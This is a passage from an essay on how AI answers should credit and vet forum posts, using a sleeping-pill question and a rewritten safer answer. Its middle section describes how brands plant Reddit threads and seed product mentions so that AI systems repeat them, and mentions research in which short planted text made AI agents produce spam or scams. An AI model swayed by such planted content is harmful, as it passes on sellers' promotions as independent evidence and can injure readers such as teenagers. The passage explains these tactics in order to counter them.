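Asking contributors for permission favours people who still log in, even though it sounds like the most respectful policy. The dead can't reply, and people who have lost their passwords or forgotten the forum probably won't.

People who have come off sleeping pills successfully may have no reason to visit the forum, while those who are still struggling stay. If an AI company used only posts whose writers had said yes this year, it could lose the woman's story because she got better and left, and its answers might make stopping look harder than it is.

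Companies should ask a contributor before they use her post in a way that exposes her or depends heavily on her, such as quoting it at length under her handle. If she doesn't reply, they can still report accurately what she wrote without naming her, which never required her permission. But if she has asked a platform not to let AI answers quote her, they should respect that, even if the answer becomes a little worse.

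### Posts that companies plant for AI to find

Crediting posters by username creates a different problem, because companies now write forum posts to appear in AI answers. The best-documented case is r/biohackers, a subreddit with roughly 830,000 members. Since late May 2026, its moderators have confined discussion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads because sellers were planting posts about both. Peptides range from approved diabetes drugs to compounds tested only in animals.

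PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) gives a moderator's description of the method. Someone posts a vague question that everybody has an opinion about, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. The thread attracts many replies, which makes AI systems more likely to use it. Accounts working for a brand then mention the product where a model will probably pick it up. Many of these accounts have posted about unrelated subjects to look ordinary, and some belong to real people the brand pays.

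One marketing firm openly offers "an army of agents" to publish blog and Reddit posts for clients. A small campaign may be enough. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* cites a Startup Fortune figure that 100 subreddits accounted for about 84% of recent brand mentions in AI answers. In June 2026, 404 Media reported on research in which as few as 13 words on a site such as Reddit could fairly consistently make AI agents produce spam or scams.

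One of the moderators told TechSpot that spotting planted posts had become a matter of "pattern recognition", and worried about punishing honest members who happened to like a product. The moderators had no control over what AI systems had already taken from older threads. Their greatest concern was injury, especially because teenagers were asking the forum about peptides that might make them taller.

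Reddit told 404 Media that its staff and automated tools remove such material on a massive scale. By July it was treating marketing aimed at chatbots as a new kind of spam, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reported that Reddit was removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Fake votes matter because Reddit Answers favours comments with high scores. Google had changed its spam policy in May to cover its AI answers explicitly.

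If AI answers display handles, an account that a company planted to promote its product gets the same prominence as the retired plumber who worked out why a boiler knocks. Readers may trust the planted account more because the handle makes it look like a real person with a history. Hiding all handles wouldn't solve this, because answers could still name the product, which is what the company wants, and readers could no longer inspect the account.

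A better policy is to treat credit and evidence separately. An AI company can name the plumber because his fix is his own work and he sells nothing. When a post recommends a product, the company should look for support from sources with nothing to gain, and leave the brand out if it finds none. Some honest fans of a supplement will go unmentioned, but they lose less than a teenager who injects something because a seller's account recommended it.

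Platforms and AI companies share the duty to look for planted posts and can't leave it to volunteer moderators. Both profit from people's trust in forums, and both have information that moderators lack. Platforms can see which accounts share an internet connection or vote together, and AI companies can see which threads their answers keep using.

### The sleeping-pill answer, rewritten

The original answer told the stranger that forum users report good results from stopping, including some who stopped all at once. An answer that met these duties might read:

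> If you have taken sleeping pills for a long time, stopping suddenly may bring your insomnia back worse than before, and with some pills it can cause seizures. It's safer to lower the dose gradually, and a doctor or pharmacist can tell you how. In a 2024 forum thread, one member wrote that she stopped over eight months while her doctor gradually lowered the dose. She was sleeping well at the time and warned others not to hurry, but her experience doesn't show how long you would need. Which pill do you take, and how long have you taken it?

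The first paragraph is the company's own advice and should be followed by a link to a medical source. The second reports one person's experience, including the date, the doctor and the warning, without generalizing from it. The joke is gone, and the herbal tea story was cut because no independent source supports it. The pharmacist is also left out, because his warning is common medical knowledge and the company can state it on better authority than an unverified forum member. If the system found no medical source, it should attribute the pharmacist's warning to a member who said he was a pharmacist.

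The answer leaves out the woman's handle, and its second link goes to the top of the thread instead of to her comment. This is a compromise between her privacy and his ability to check, since a determined reader could still find her. If she had asked AI companies not to use her post, the answer would omit the second paragraph but keep the advice.

The rewritten answer has 101 words, about seven times as many as the original's 14. Some people won't read to the end, so the warning comes first. The answer also sounds much less certain. The stranger wanted to hear that he could stop, but he gets one woman's story, a question and a suggestion to see somebody. He may find this annoying and try another chatbot that just tells him yes. A company that takes more care than its competitors could lose users this way, which is one reason for platforms to require the same standard from every licensee.

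The other parties have little to do. The platform should supply the date and the replies, and pass on any complaint from the woman. The moderators should leave the pharmacist's correction in place. The stranger should answer the question about his pills, and if he tells his sister about the woman on the forum, he should mention the doctor. If the system was given no thread and relied only on its training, it should give only the first paragraph.
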